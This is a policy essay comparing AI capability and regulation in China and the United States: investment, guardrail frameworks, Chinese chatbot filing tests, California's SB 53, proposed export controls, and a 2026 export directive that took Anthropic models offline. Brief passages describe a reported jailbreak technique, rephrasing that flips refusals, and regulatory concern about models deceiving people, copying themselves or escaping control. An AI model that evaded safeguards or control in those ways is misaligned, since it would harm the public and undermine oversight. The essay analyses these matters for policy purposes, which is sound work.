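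Spending on data centers and chips is a better guide to future capability, and the United States outspends China by about six to one. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 and puts American investment in data centers at about $800 billion. Capital Group, an investment firm, found that capital spending by large American technology companies was 7.5 times that of their Chinese counterparts in 2025 and would be 6.7 times as much in 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The ratio is falling slightly while the difference in dollars grows. Export controls also prevent Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, even when they have the money.

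Revenue is more lopsided. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* puts the combined AI revenue of Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and a smaller developer, MiniMax, at about $11 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion. The comparison is rough. Including six Chinese companies and only two American ones makes the gap look smaller, but the Chinese total leaves out some of ByteDance's and Alibaba's AI business because it mainly counts their sales of access to models. Some of the Chinese companies are growing very fast. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August.

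Chinese developers' revenue can understate how widely their models are used, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the same model for less. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarizes Epoch's account of one example, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash. Z.ai published the weights on August 26, 2026, and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by September 15 there were 26. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

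Revenue affects frontier capability because it helps pay for the next round of chips and training. Logan Wright of Rhodium expects that Chinese laboratories will find it much harder to grow sustainably and will depend heavily on a favorable stock market, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026).

### Talent

China may have an advantage in talent, partly because it has a very large number of science and engineering graduates. Some prominent researchers have also come home from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. DeepSeek's success suggests that Chinese companies can also do well with people trained in China.

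Qian replies that a few famous returnees are not an exodus. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese researchers make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips for testing ideas.

The figure of 87 in 100 covers only people who had already moved to the United States, so it does not measure how many good researchers now stay in China from the start. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but that could equally be a sign of strength, since DeepSeek still got fairly close to the frontier. Qian concludes only that any brain drain would be too slow to change the outcome during a slowdown, and the evidence supports that.

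### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and has been building power stations and transmission lines quickly. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, roughly three times what the world's data centers are likely to need. American developers have no comparable surplus, so on this view China could eventually run more AI than the United States.

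Qian objects that China has less electricity per person than the United States, that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that electricity is no substitute for advanced chips. The first two objections are weak. A data center needs power in one place, whatever the national average per person, and Goldman's estimate concerns capacity that industry would not be using. The third is much stronger. Cheap power makes inefficient chips easier to run, but a company still needs enough of them. Moody's forecasts also suggest that power alone will not put China ahead. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that the ratings agency expects American data-center capacity to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 and China's to reach 67, widening the absolute gap even though China's capacity grows faster. If China solved its chip problem, electricity would become a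 much more serious advantage.

### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that companies across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose the models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customize them.

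The committees cite data from OpenRouter. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of American requests on the service, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

The committees warn that these data may greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies that download a model and run it on their own servers don't appear in OpenRouter's records. The data could also overstate it, because companies that buy everything directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear either. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that the spending firm Ramp found only 6.1% of its customers who pay for AI were paying in July for platforms that offer open and Chinese models,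 and that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

Tokens are also a poor measure of economic value. In September, Chinese models handled 46.4% of tokens on OpenRouter and American models 35.7%. Anthropic handled only 14.8% but took more than half of the money spent there, Exame reports. The shares also fluctuate. In July, *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) put Chinese traffic at more than four times the American total.

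The committees looked closely at three companies:

- Airbnb, the rental platform, told them that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility". But it told CNBC that its AI runs primarily on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited", as Cheng notes.
- DoorDash, which delivers food, uses Chinese models with precautions. It treats everything that goes into or comes out of a model as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files.
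- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which makes Grok, had bought the company in August.

The committees fear that Americans will come to depend on Chinese models as they once did on Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. Cursor's plans suggest that switching away from Chinese models may be easier, at least for a company whose owner makes its own models. The committees expect that replacing a model could take months and that altered copies will be hard to trace. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, according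 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

Wide adoption gives China influence over the tools that other people build on, but it probably does less to improve China's next frontier model. When a customer runs Qwen privately, Alibaba receives no fee that could fund further training and sees no requests that it could use as training data.

### Factories, robots and several races at once

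China may gain more from using AI in its own economy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a loop in which Chinese manufacturers use open models, collect data from factories and improve their systems with that data. Deploying open models takes relatively little computing power, so export controls on training chips might not stop this loop.

Chinese companies are also strong in robotics and automated driving. The robot maker Unitree earned an adjusted profit of about $87 million, and Pony AI launched Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Croatia in April 2026. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August 2026 that robotics was approaching its own "ChatGPT moment" but first needed critical breakthroughs in software (Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). In an October 2025 survey by the public relations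 firm Edelman, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans, Fortune reports.

For these reasons, some analysts reject the idea of a single race. A speaker on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that American companies are racing toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, while China is running several races. Chinese developers want to keep pace with the best American models, but they are also trying to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and to get AI to as many users as possible, partly by giving models away. A country could fall behind in building the most capable models and still do well in the other efforts.

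### Which lead the argument needs

The United States leads China in computing power, investment, revenue and, by a smaller margin, the capability of frontier models. It does not lead in electricity, and its lead in robotics, industrial use and open-weight models is doubtful. It still seems to be ahead in talent, thanks in part to researchers from China.

The rest of the argument is about speed. If restraint takes time that a rival can use to catch up, the relevant lead is in frontier capability, measured in months. If an American developer spends three extra months making a model safer and everyone else carries on as before, it gives up three months of its lead. The delay does not give China any chips or change how quickly Chinese factories install robots. Computing power still matters, because it limits how quickly a Chinese developer could take advantage of an American pause.

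If customers leave for cheaper Chinese models with fewer restrictions, American companies may loosen the restrictions on their own models to win those customers back, even if their best models are far more capable.

Qian argues that people in Washington combine these contests into a single "but China" argument. Because China is always ahead in something, no American lead at the frontier ever seems large enough to allow a slowdown.

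## What makes one set of guardrails weaker than another

People who agree that Chinese developers face weaker guardrails may mean quite different things by it. In May 2026, after discussing AI guardrails with Xi in Beijing, Trump was asked what kind he had in mind. He answered "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026).

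Engineers often use "guardrail" narrowly. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines it as a filter between a model and its user that checks each output against a policy and suppresses or changes any that don't comply. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) uses the word for any technical, procedural or ethical boundary that keeps AI within safe and lawful limits. A country could have strict laws and poor filters, or the reverse, so people using different definitions could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether its guardrails are weak.

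To compare countries, one has to ask two questions about each guardrail. Where does it sit, and whom does it protect from whom?

### Where a guardrail sits

A guardrail can be a written law, the enforcement of that law, a company's practice or a model's behavior, and each can exist without the others. For example, a legislature can forbid companies to release a chatbot that will help someone build a weapon. Inspectors can test chatbots and fine companies that break the law. A company can run its own tests and hold back a model that fails them, whether or not the law requires it. The model can refuse when a user asks for help building a weapon.

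Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose scoring national policies from 1 to 5, with the detail of a rule scored separately from its legal force. Singapore's governance framework for companies is detailed but voluntary, so it would get a 2 for legal force, while the European Union's AI Act would get a 5. The scores cover only written policy, so a well-drafted law can score highly even if officials rarely apply it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) warns that people use "AI regulation" for both voluntary guidelines and binding rules, and that citizens who mistake a guideline for a law may trust AI products too much.

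The four places are connected. A law against AI help with weapons works by changing what companies do, which changes how their models behave. Counting one protection four times because it appears in all four places would make a country look stricter than it is.

People can judge how safe a chatbot is today from the model's behavior and the company's practice. To judge whether that safety would survive a price war or a new chief executive, they need to look at the law and its enforcement. Law matters more in a race to the bottom, because a company can drop a voluntary practice overnight, while a government usually needs longer to repeal a law.

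### Whom it protects from whom

The guardrails in this dispute protect in four directions:

- Users from companies. Examples are limits on what a company may do with people's conversations, and rules against manipulating them.
- Citizens from the state. A rule might require the police to get a court's permission before they search chat records or use AI to track someone.
- The public from misuse or accidents. This covers both criminals who use a model to attack a hospital and a model that causes damage nobody intended.
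- The state from speech it dislikes. A government might forbid models to criticize its leaders or to contradict its account of history.

The same tool can serve several of these purposes. Sheehan notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that governments can use disclosure requirements and model audits to control speech or to give the public oversight of automated decisions. Judging a country's guardrails therefore requires knowing what its auditors look for, not only whether it audits models. The official wording may not make this clear. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", as Sheehan points out, so a requirement for *anquan* could concern a user's safety, the security of the state or both.

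A guardrail is weaker than another if it protects less, which is different from blocking less. A model that refused every question about computer security would not help attackers, but it also would not help the people who fix the flaws attackers use. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a general version of this point for models that can produce any finite text. A filter can block everything a policy forbids and pass everything it permits only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether that output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Some of those outputs might have helped people notice a danger or find a remedy.

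### When "weaker" is clear, and when it depends on weights

Four places and four directions make 16 combinations. If one country's guardrails protect no better than another's in any combination, and worse in at least one, they are weaker on every reasonable view of what matters.

If each country is stricter somewhere, an overall ranking depends on how much each kind of protection counts. Suppose that someone scores two imaginary countries from 0 to 10, leaving censorship aside for the moment:

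| Protection | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users from companies | 9 | 5 |
| Citizens from the state | 2 | 5 |
| The public from misuse or accidents | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Country B has the weaker guardrails under an ordinary average of the three scores, but country A does under a geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. The result changes because a high score in one row can fully offset a low score in another in an ordinary average, while very low scores pull a geometric mean down more.

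The ranking also depends on the weights. If protection from companies has weight w and protection from the state has weight v, country A has the higher weighted average when 9w + 2v > 5w + 5v, which simplifies to 4w > 3v. A therefore ranks higher when the weights are equal, and B ranks higher when protection from the state counts twice as much.

No calculation can determine how much each topic should count in a guardrail score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build country rankings, says that "weights are essentially value judgements". Equal weighting is also a judgment, and it can produce unequal weights by accident. If every question counts equally, a topic split into six questions counts for more than a topic with two. The handbook adds that if a gain on one goal should never make up for a loss on another, neither an arithmetic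 nor a geometric average is suitable.

Prabhakar and colleagues would let researchers set their own weights only if they declare and justify them before scoring and also publish the result with equal weights. This stops a researcher from adjusting the weights until the preferred country wins. They advise readers to look at the category scores first, because a high total can hide a bad result in one category. They also warn that the steps on their scale may not be equal, so going from 1 to 2 may matter more or less than going from 4 to 5.

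People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on some rankings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Four people think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health, respectively. All four would prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health, because each values a unit of health more. Similarly, if everyone agreed that protection from the state matters between one and a half and three times as much as protection from companies, they would all rank country B above country A by the weighted average.

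The argument about racing may not need an overall ranking of guardrails. Premise 2 leads to premise 3, that weaker guardrails make development faster, so the guardrails that matter there are the ones that slow developers down or cost them money. A country might let its police read anyone's messages without speeding up its AI companies. That would be a serious failure to protect citizens, but it would not by itself give another country's developers a reason to cut their safety tests.

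### Five invented cases

A government could require every chatbot to pass an examination before release, but ask only about the country's leaders and history and ban any model that gives the wrong answers. Even if officials enforced this law and it changed how models behaved, it would only protect the state from speech. It would not protect the public from misuse, because the examiners would never check whether a chatbot leaks users' secrets or explains how to attack a power station. They could add such checks later, and the country would already have an office to carry them out.

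A second country has a strict privacy law. It bars companies from selling conversations or keeping them for more than a week, and the regulator fines violators. Users have strong protection from companies in both law and enforcement, but the law exempts the police and so gives users no direct protection from the state. It still helps them a little by accident, because the police cannot seize a conversation that the company has already deleted.

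A company might promise, without any legal duty, to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and to delay any model that fails, and it might keep that promise even when it loses customers because of a delay. This guardrail in company practice protects the public from misuse and may do more good than many laws, but a comparison based only on legal texts would miss it. Because there is no law or enforcement behind it, nobody can make the company keep its promise next year or make its competitors promise anything.

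In another country, the law requires such tests, but no official has ever asked to see one. Some companies may comply anyway, out of caution or because their customers insist, and they pay for tests that their less careful competitors skip. A future government could also start enforcing the law without passing a new one. If all we know about two countries is that one has this unenforced law and the other has the company that keeps its promise, neither has weaker guardrails on every count.

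Finally, suppose that a model refuses to discuss an opposition party but readily writes software for breaking into a bank. A count of its refusals might make it look cautious, even though it protects the state from speech without protecting the public from misuse. Its behavior also doesn't show whether the law requires the silence on politics or the company chose it to avoid trouble.

### Does censorship count?

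Many people would not call that model's political refusals a guardrail, because they think a guardrail should protect people, whereas censorship protects rulers at the people's expense. Alex Colville argues in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, warns American negotiators that Beijing counts ideological control and regime security as core parts of AI safety. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that common definitions of AI safety leave out protecting people from their governments.

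The objection is right that stricter political censorship usually means less protection for citizens, because freedom to criticize the government helps protect them from the state. Censorship can also endanger the wider public, for instance if a chatbot is barred from mentioning an epidemic that officials deny.

Censorship restrains developers too. A company that must keep forbidden opinions out of its model has to filter data, train the model to refuse and test the results, all of which takes staff and time. Anyone who argues that Chinese developers are faster because they face fewer restraints has to count this work. Heavy censorship weakens the claim that Chinese developers work without restraint, but it also supports the claim that Chinese citizens lack protection from the state.

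It therefore makes sense to record censorship separately and never add it to the other three directions. If censorship counted as another kind of protection, a country that censored heavily could never be weaker on every count than one that did not, however badly it treated its people.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a rule protects the public or the state, because governments rarely describe a rule as protection for themselves. A ban on content that threatens "social stability" might cover both a call to burn down a neighborhood and a complaint about a corrupt mayor. Banning the first protects the public and banning the second protects the state, so a fair comparison has to assess them separately. It would also be wrong to dismiss a whole law because part of it censors. Sheehan criticizes foreign commentators who treat Chinese AI rules as meaningless or use them as a political prop,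 and argues that the specific requirements matter.

### Are these categories Western?

Someone may object that the comparison assumes its conclusion, because its categories come from one side's ethics and so favor that side. Measuring how well guardrails protect "citizens from the state" means treating the government as a danger, as liberal political thought often does. A person who sees the state mainly as a protector might care more about public order and regard the American tolerance of harmful speech as the weaker guardrail.

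The categories are compatible with this view because they record who is protected from whom, including the protection that a censoring government wants for itself. Most of the disagreement is about how much weight each protection should get. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) makes a similar point about human rights. No government publicly defends slavery or genocide, and cultures that disagree about rights often disagree about which should come first. An American who ranks China lower overall therefore has to defend a set of weights, and so does a Chinese official who ranks the United States lower. Neither could avoid this by appealing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, since Canca (2019) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that the declaration cannot replace ethics.

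The objection is weaker when a government uses it to speak for everyone in the country. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* warns that people can disregard a value such as privacy by claiming that the local culture lacks it. Wang adds that Beijing's stated priorities do not represent all the concerns of people in China, partly because the state suppresses people who voice other concerns. Chinese and American users have much the same complaint when their bank details leak.

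Americans who say that Chinese developers face weaker guardrails on ethics and data usually have their own standards in mind. Testing the claim against those standards is fair, as long as nobody presents the result as one that people with other values must accept.

### The questions to answer for each country

The evidence on China and the United States comes from statutes, enforcement records, company policies and tests of models. For each country, it has to answer these questions:

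| Protection | Written law | Enforcement | Company practice | Model's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users from companies | What may companies collect, keep and use for training? | Do regulators or courts punish companies that break the rules? | Do companies protect users more than the law requires? | Does the model deceive users or reveal private data? |
| Citizens from the state | When may officials search data or use AI to watch people? | Can an independent court stop them? | Do companies resist or publish official demands for data? | Does the model help officials to track or profile critics? |
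| The public from misuse or accidents | Must developers test for dangerous abilities before release? | Does anyone check the tests and block unsafe releases? | Do developers publish safety frameworks and follow them? | Does the model refuse to help with attacks, even when users try to trick it? |
| The state from speech it dislikes (recorded separately) | What must models not say? | Do officials examine models and punish violations? | Do companies censor more than the law requires? | Which political questions does the model refuse or answer with the official line? |

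## The rules AI developers must follow in China and the United States

A company must put a chatbot through a government review before opening it to the public in China. The review deals mainly with the content of the chatbot's answers. The United States has no such review, but California requires the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to follow them. In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to force a finished model offline.

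### A new chatbot in China

A Chinese company that has trained a chatbot must comply with three regulations before offering it to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, is the main enforcer of all three.

The oldest of these regulations took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, such as the software that chooses the next video in a feed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) summarizes it as a duty to file algorithms with the CAC and a ban on using them to manipulate opinion. The regulation also covers software that generates content, so the Hangzhou company has to file too. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023 and require the company to verify its users' real identities and label what its model generates.

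China's regulation for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, compete fairly, respect people's rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which almost any general chatbot could do.

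The company tests its model against a technical standard, or hires someone to do so, and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials examine the documents and test the model with their own questions. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to a public list, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024. The company cannot lawfully launch its chatbot without this step, although the Chinese word for it, *beian* (备案), means putting something on record. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime.

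The Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model of any ability, study it and use it internally without filing anything. This leaves a large gap in protection against a model escaping its developer's control, because such a model could do damage before the public had used it.

### What a chatbot must do to pass

The technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, dates from April 2025 and lists 31 types of risk under five headings: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. The content heading includes inciting subversion and promoting terrorism, violence and pornography, so it covers protection of both the state and the public. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it spells out how to meet the binding rules.

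It grew out of a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, which set these sample sizes and pass rates:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training text, checked by software | 10% of all the text | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
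| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Some of the questions the model should answer are about China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, so it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

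Levy and Perl argue that no major system of AI rules defines acceptable risk in numbers. China's pass rates are a partial exception, though they measure content and leave room for error. A model can pass even if it answers one forbidden question in 20. With a sample of only 300 questions, a model that would refuse 93% of all such questions has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95% by luck. The wording of the questions matters more than this sampling error. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in phrasing switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A model could therefore pass the official questions and fail the same questions rephrased.

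The filing does not include a test of whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or might evade human control. TC260-003 told companies to watch for models deceiving people, copying themselves or being used to make weapons, but it set no test or pass rate for these risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, and recommends that regulators make tests for catastrophic risk compulsory.

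Chinese officials know about these dangers. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee helped write, was updated in September 2025. It covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. A government-affiliated institute has tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often a non-expert could get complete attack code from a model. No rule makes a chatbot's release depend on the results of such tests.

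### Other Chinese rules and their status

Several other rules apply to the Hangzhou company, some of them only after its chatbot opens:

- **Labels.** Since September 2025, generated text, images, sound and video must carry a label that people can notice, and the file itself must carry a hidden one. Online platforms have to check for these labels.
- **Cybersecurity Law.** An amendment of October 2025, in force since January 2026, added AI to this law for the first time. It calls for monitoring and assessing AI risks and for stronger oversight, but leaves the details to other rules.
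- **Ethics review.** Trial rules in force since December 2023 require ethics committees for sensitive research. Outside experts must give a second opinion on algorithms that can mobilize the public and on highly autonomous systems that could endanger people. This is one of the few requirements that reach research. The industry ministry published a draft version specifically for AI in August 2025.
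- **Incident reporting.** Since November 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Guidelines on AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but they are only advice.
- **Companion chatbots.** In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. The company would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide.
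- **Agents.** A standard on the safety of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, heads a list of 29 mandatory national standards that 国家标准委 (2026), the standards authority, plans to have written or revised.

Chinese officials can also act without waiting for a new regulation. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. A state cybersecurity center warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

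### Announcement 48 and models that leave China

The rules above govern services inside China, while a separate catalogue lists technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a license. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the catalogue in Announcement 48. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of six of the 23 and require licenses for the other 17.

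The proposed bans cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, agents built for highly sensitive settings such as national defense, and models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. A model trained on "important data", a broader category, would need a license unless the data were lawfully public. It would also be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met several further conditions.

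Large models have an entry of their own. Their developers would need a license to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognized measure of performance, use, safety or training efficiency, among others.

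ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model reaches the computing threshold. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, meet the size threshold. Many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computing needed to train them, so operation counts understate how capable they are. Developers could avoid the size threshold by building slightly smaller models. The top-ten test is vaguer because the draft does not name a ranking, and testers rank the same models differently.

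How a company brings a covered model to foreign users would decide what it has to do. In answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry distinguished these cases:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or another online service | No export license |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No export license |
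| By downloading weights in a new open release | License, granted automatically |
| From a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | License, which officials may grant automatically |
| From a copy on other servers abroad | Ordinary license |

In July 2026 some observers, including MacCarthy, expected more restrictions. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might judge the strongest models too dangerous to release, especially in open form. The October draft does not go that far, because it promises automatic licenses for open releases. However, it would give officials a procedure they could later use to refuse a license.

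The ministry says the controls will keep AI under human control and stop attackers from obtaining dangerous tools, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That reason fits the ban on malicious code but fits the entry for large models less well, because an exporter would not have to show that the model was safe. ChinaTalk classes that entry as mainly a protection for Chinese intellectual property.

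One part of the announcement took effect at once, on October 16. Companies must now register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal was already under way. The rule probably covers foreign takeovers because of Manus, a Chinese AI agent startup that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government had the deal reversed. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale would need an export license.

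The comment period closed on November 15. Two days later, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, still described the bans and licenses as proposals and only the registration as binding.

### The same chatbot in the United States

A company in San Francisco can release a similar chatbot without showing it to any federal agency. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, though general laws, such as those on fraud and unsafe products, still apply.

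President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to a federal safety rule for frontier models. Companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report their safety tests to the government, though they did not need its approval. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Levy and Perl attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but Trump signed that order three days later. Order 14179 told agencies to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American AI leadership.

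Federal testing of AI models is now voluntary for developers. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements let government scientists test models before release, but no law requires a developer to sign one or to wait for the results. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up another voluntary framework, DW reports.

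### California and New York

The San Francisco company has more duties under state law, provided that it is large enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold;
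- follow that framework;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model;
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from models that it uses internally.

The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

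California's SB 53 covers catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons, and a company's internal use of its models, both of which the Chinese filing leaves out. But the company chooses its own tests and thresholds, and no official checks the model or can block its release. A developer could comply with most of the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it exactly. Chinese officials do test the model, but they don't test whether it would help with weapons.

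New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is nearly identical to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. Developers do not have to follow it until January 1, 2027.

California also regulates companion chatbots. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to software if they might mistake it for a person, maintain a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break. These duties resemble those in the Chinese draft.

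### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with equivalent rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In an executive order in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

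An executive order generally cannot cancel a state law. Zhang and colleagues note that this would take an act of Congress, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. A federal law could also add protection. MacCarthy says a House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have models reviewed before release for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The bill was still a draft in July 2026.

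### Export controls as a brake on releases

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model without any AI law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a smaller group. On June 12, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

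The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The warning came from Amazon, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The technique mainly involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and in the demonstration it found a few minor, already known weaknesses. Anthropic said that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

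Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem and the government did not give its reasons in detail. Anthropic's complaint about procedure is easier to assess. The letter did not explain the security concern, and the government had not published a standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks. Anthropic said it would support a power to block unsafe models if a law set out a transparent and fair process.

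The order lasted 18 days. Officials first let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. OpenAI did so but said this should not become the normal way to release models.

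Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. MacCarthy describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The directive was a strong guardrail in that it took a widely used product offline within hours. But it was poorly targeted against misuse, because its terms did not bar American criminals from using the model. It also gives other developers little guidance on how to avoid a similar order.

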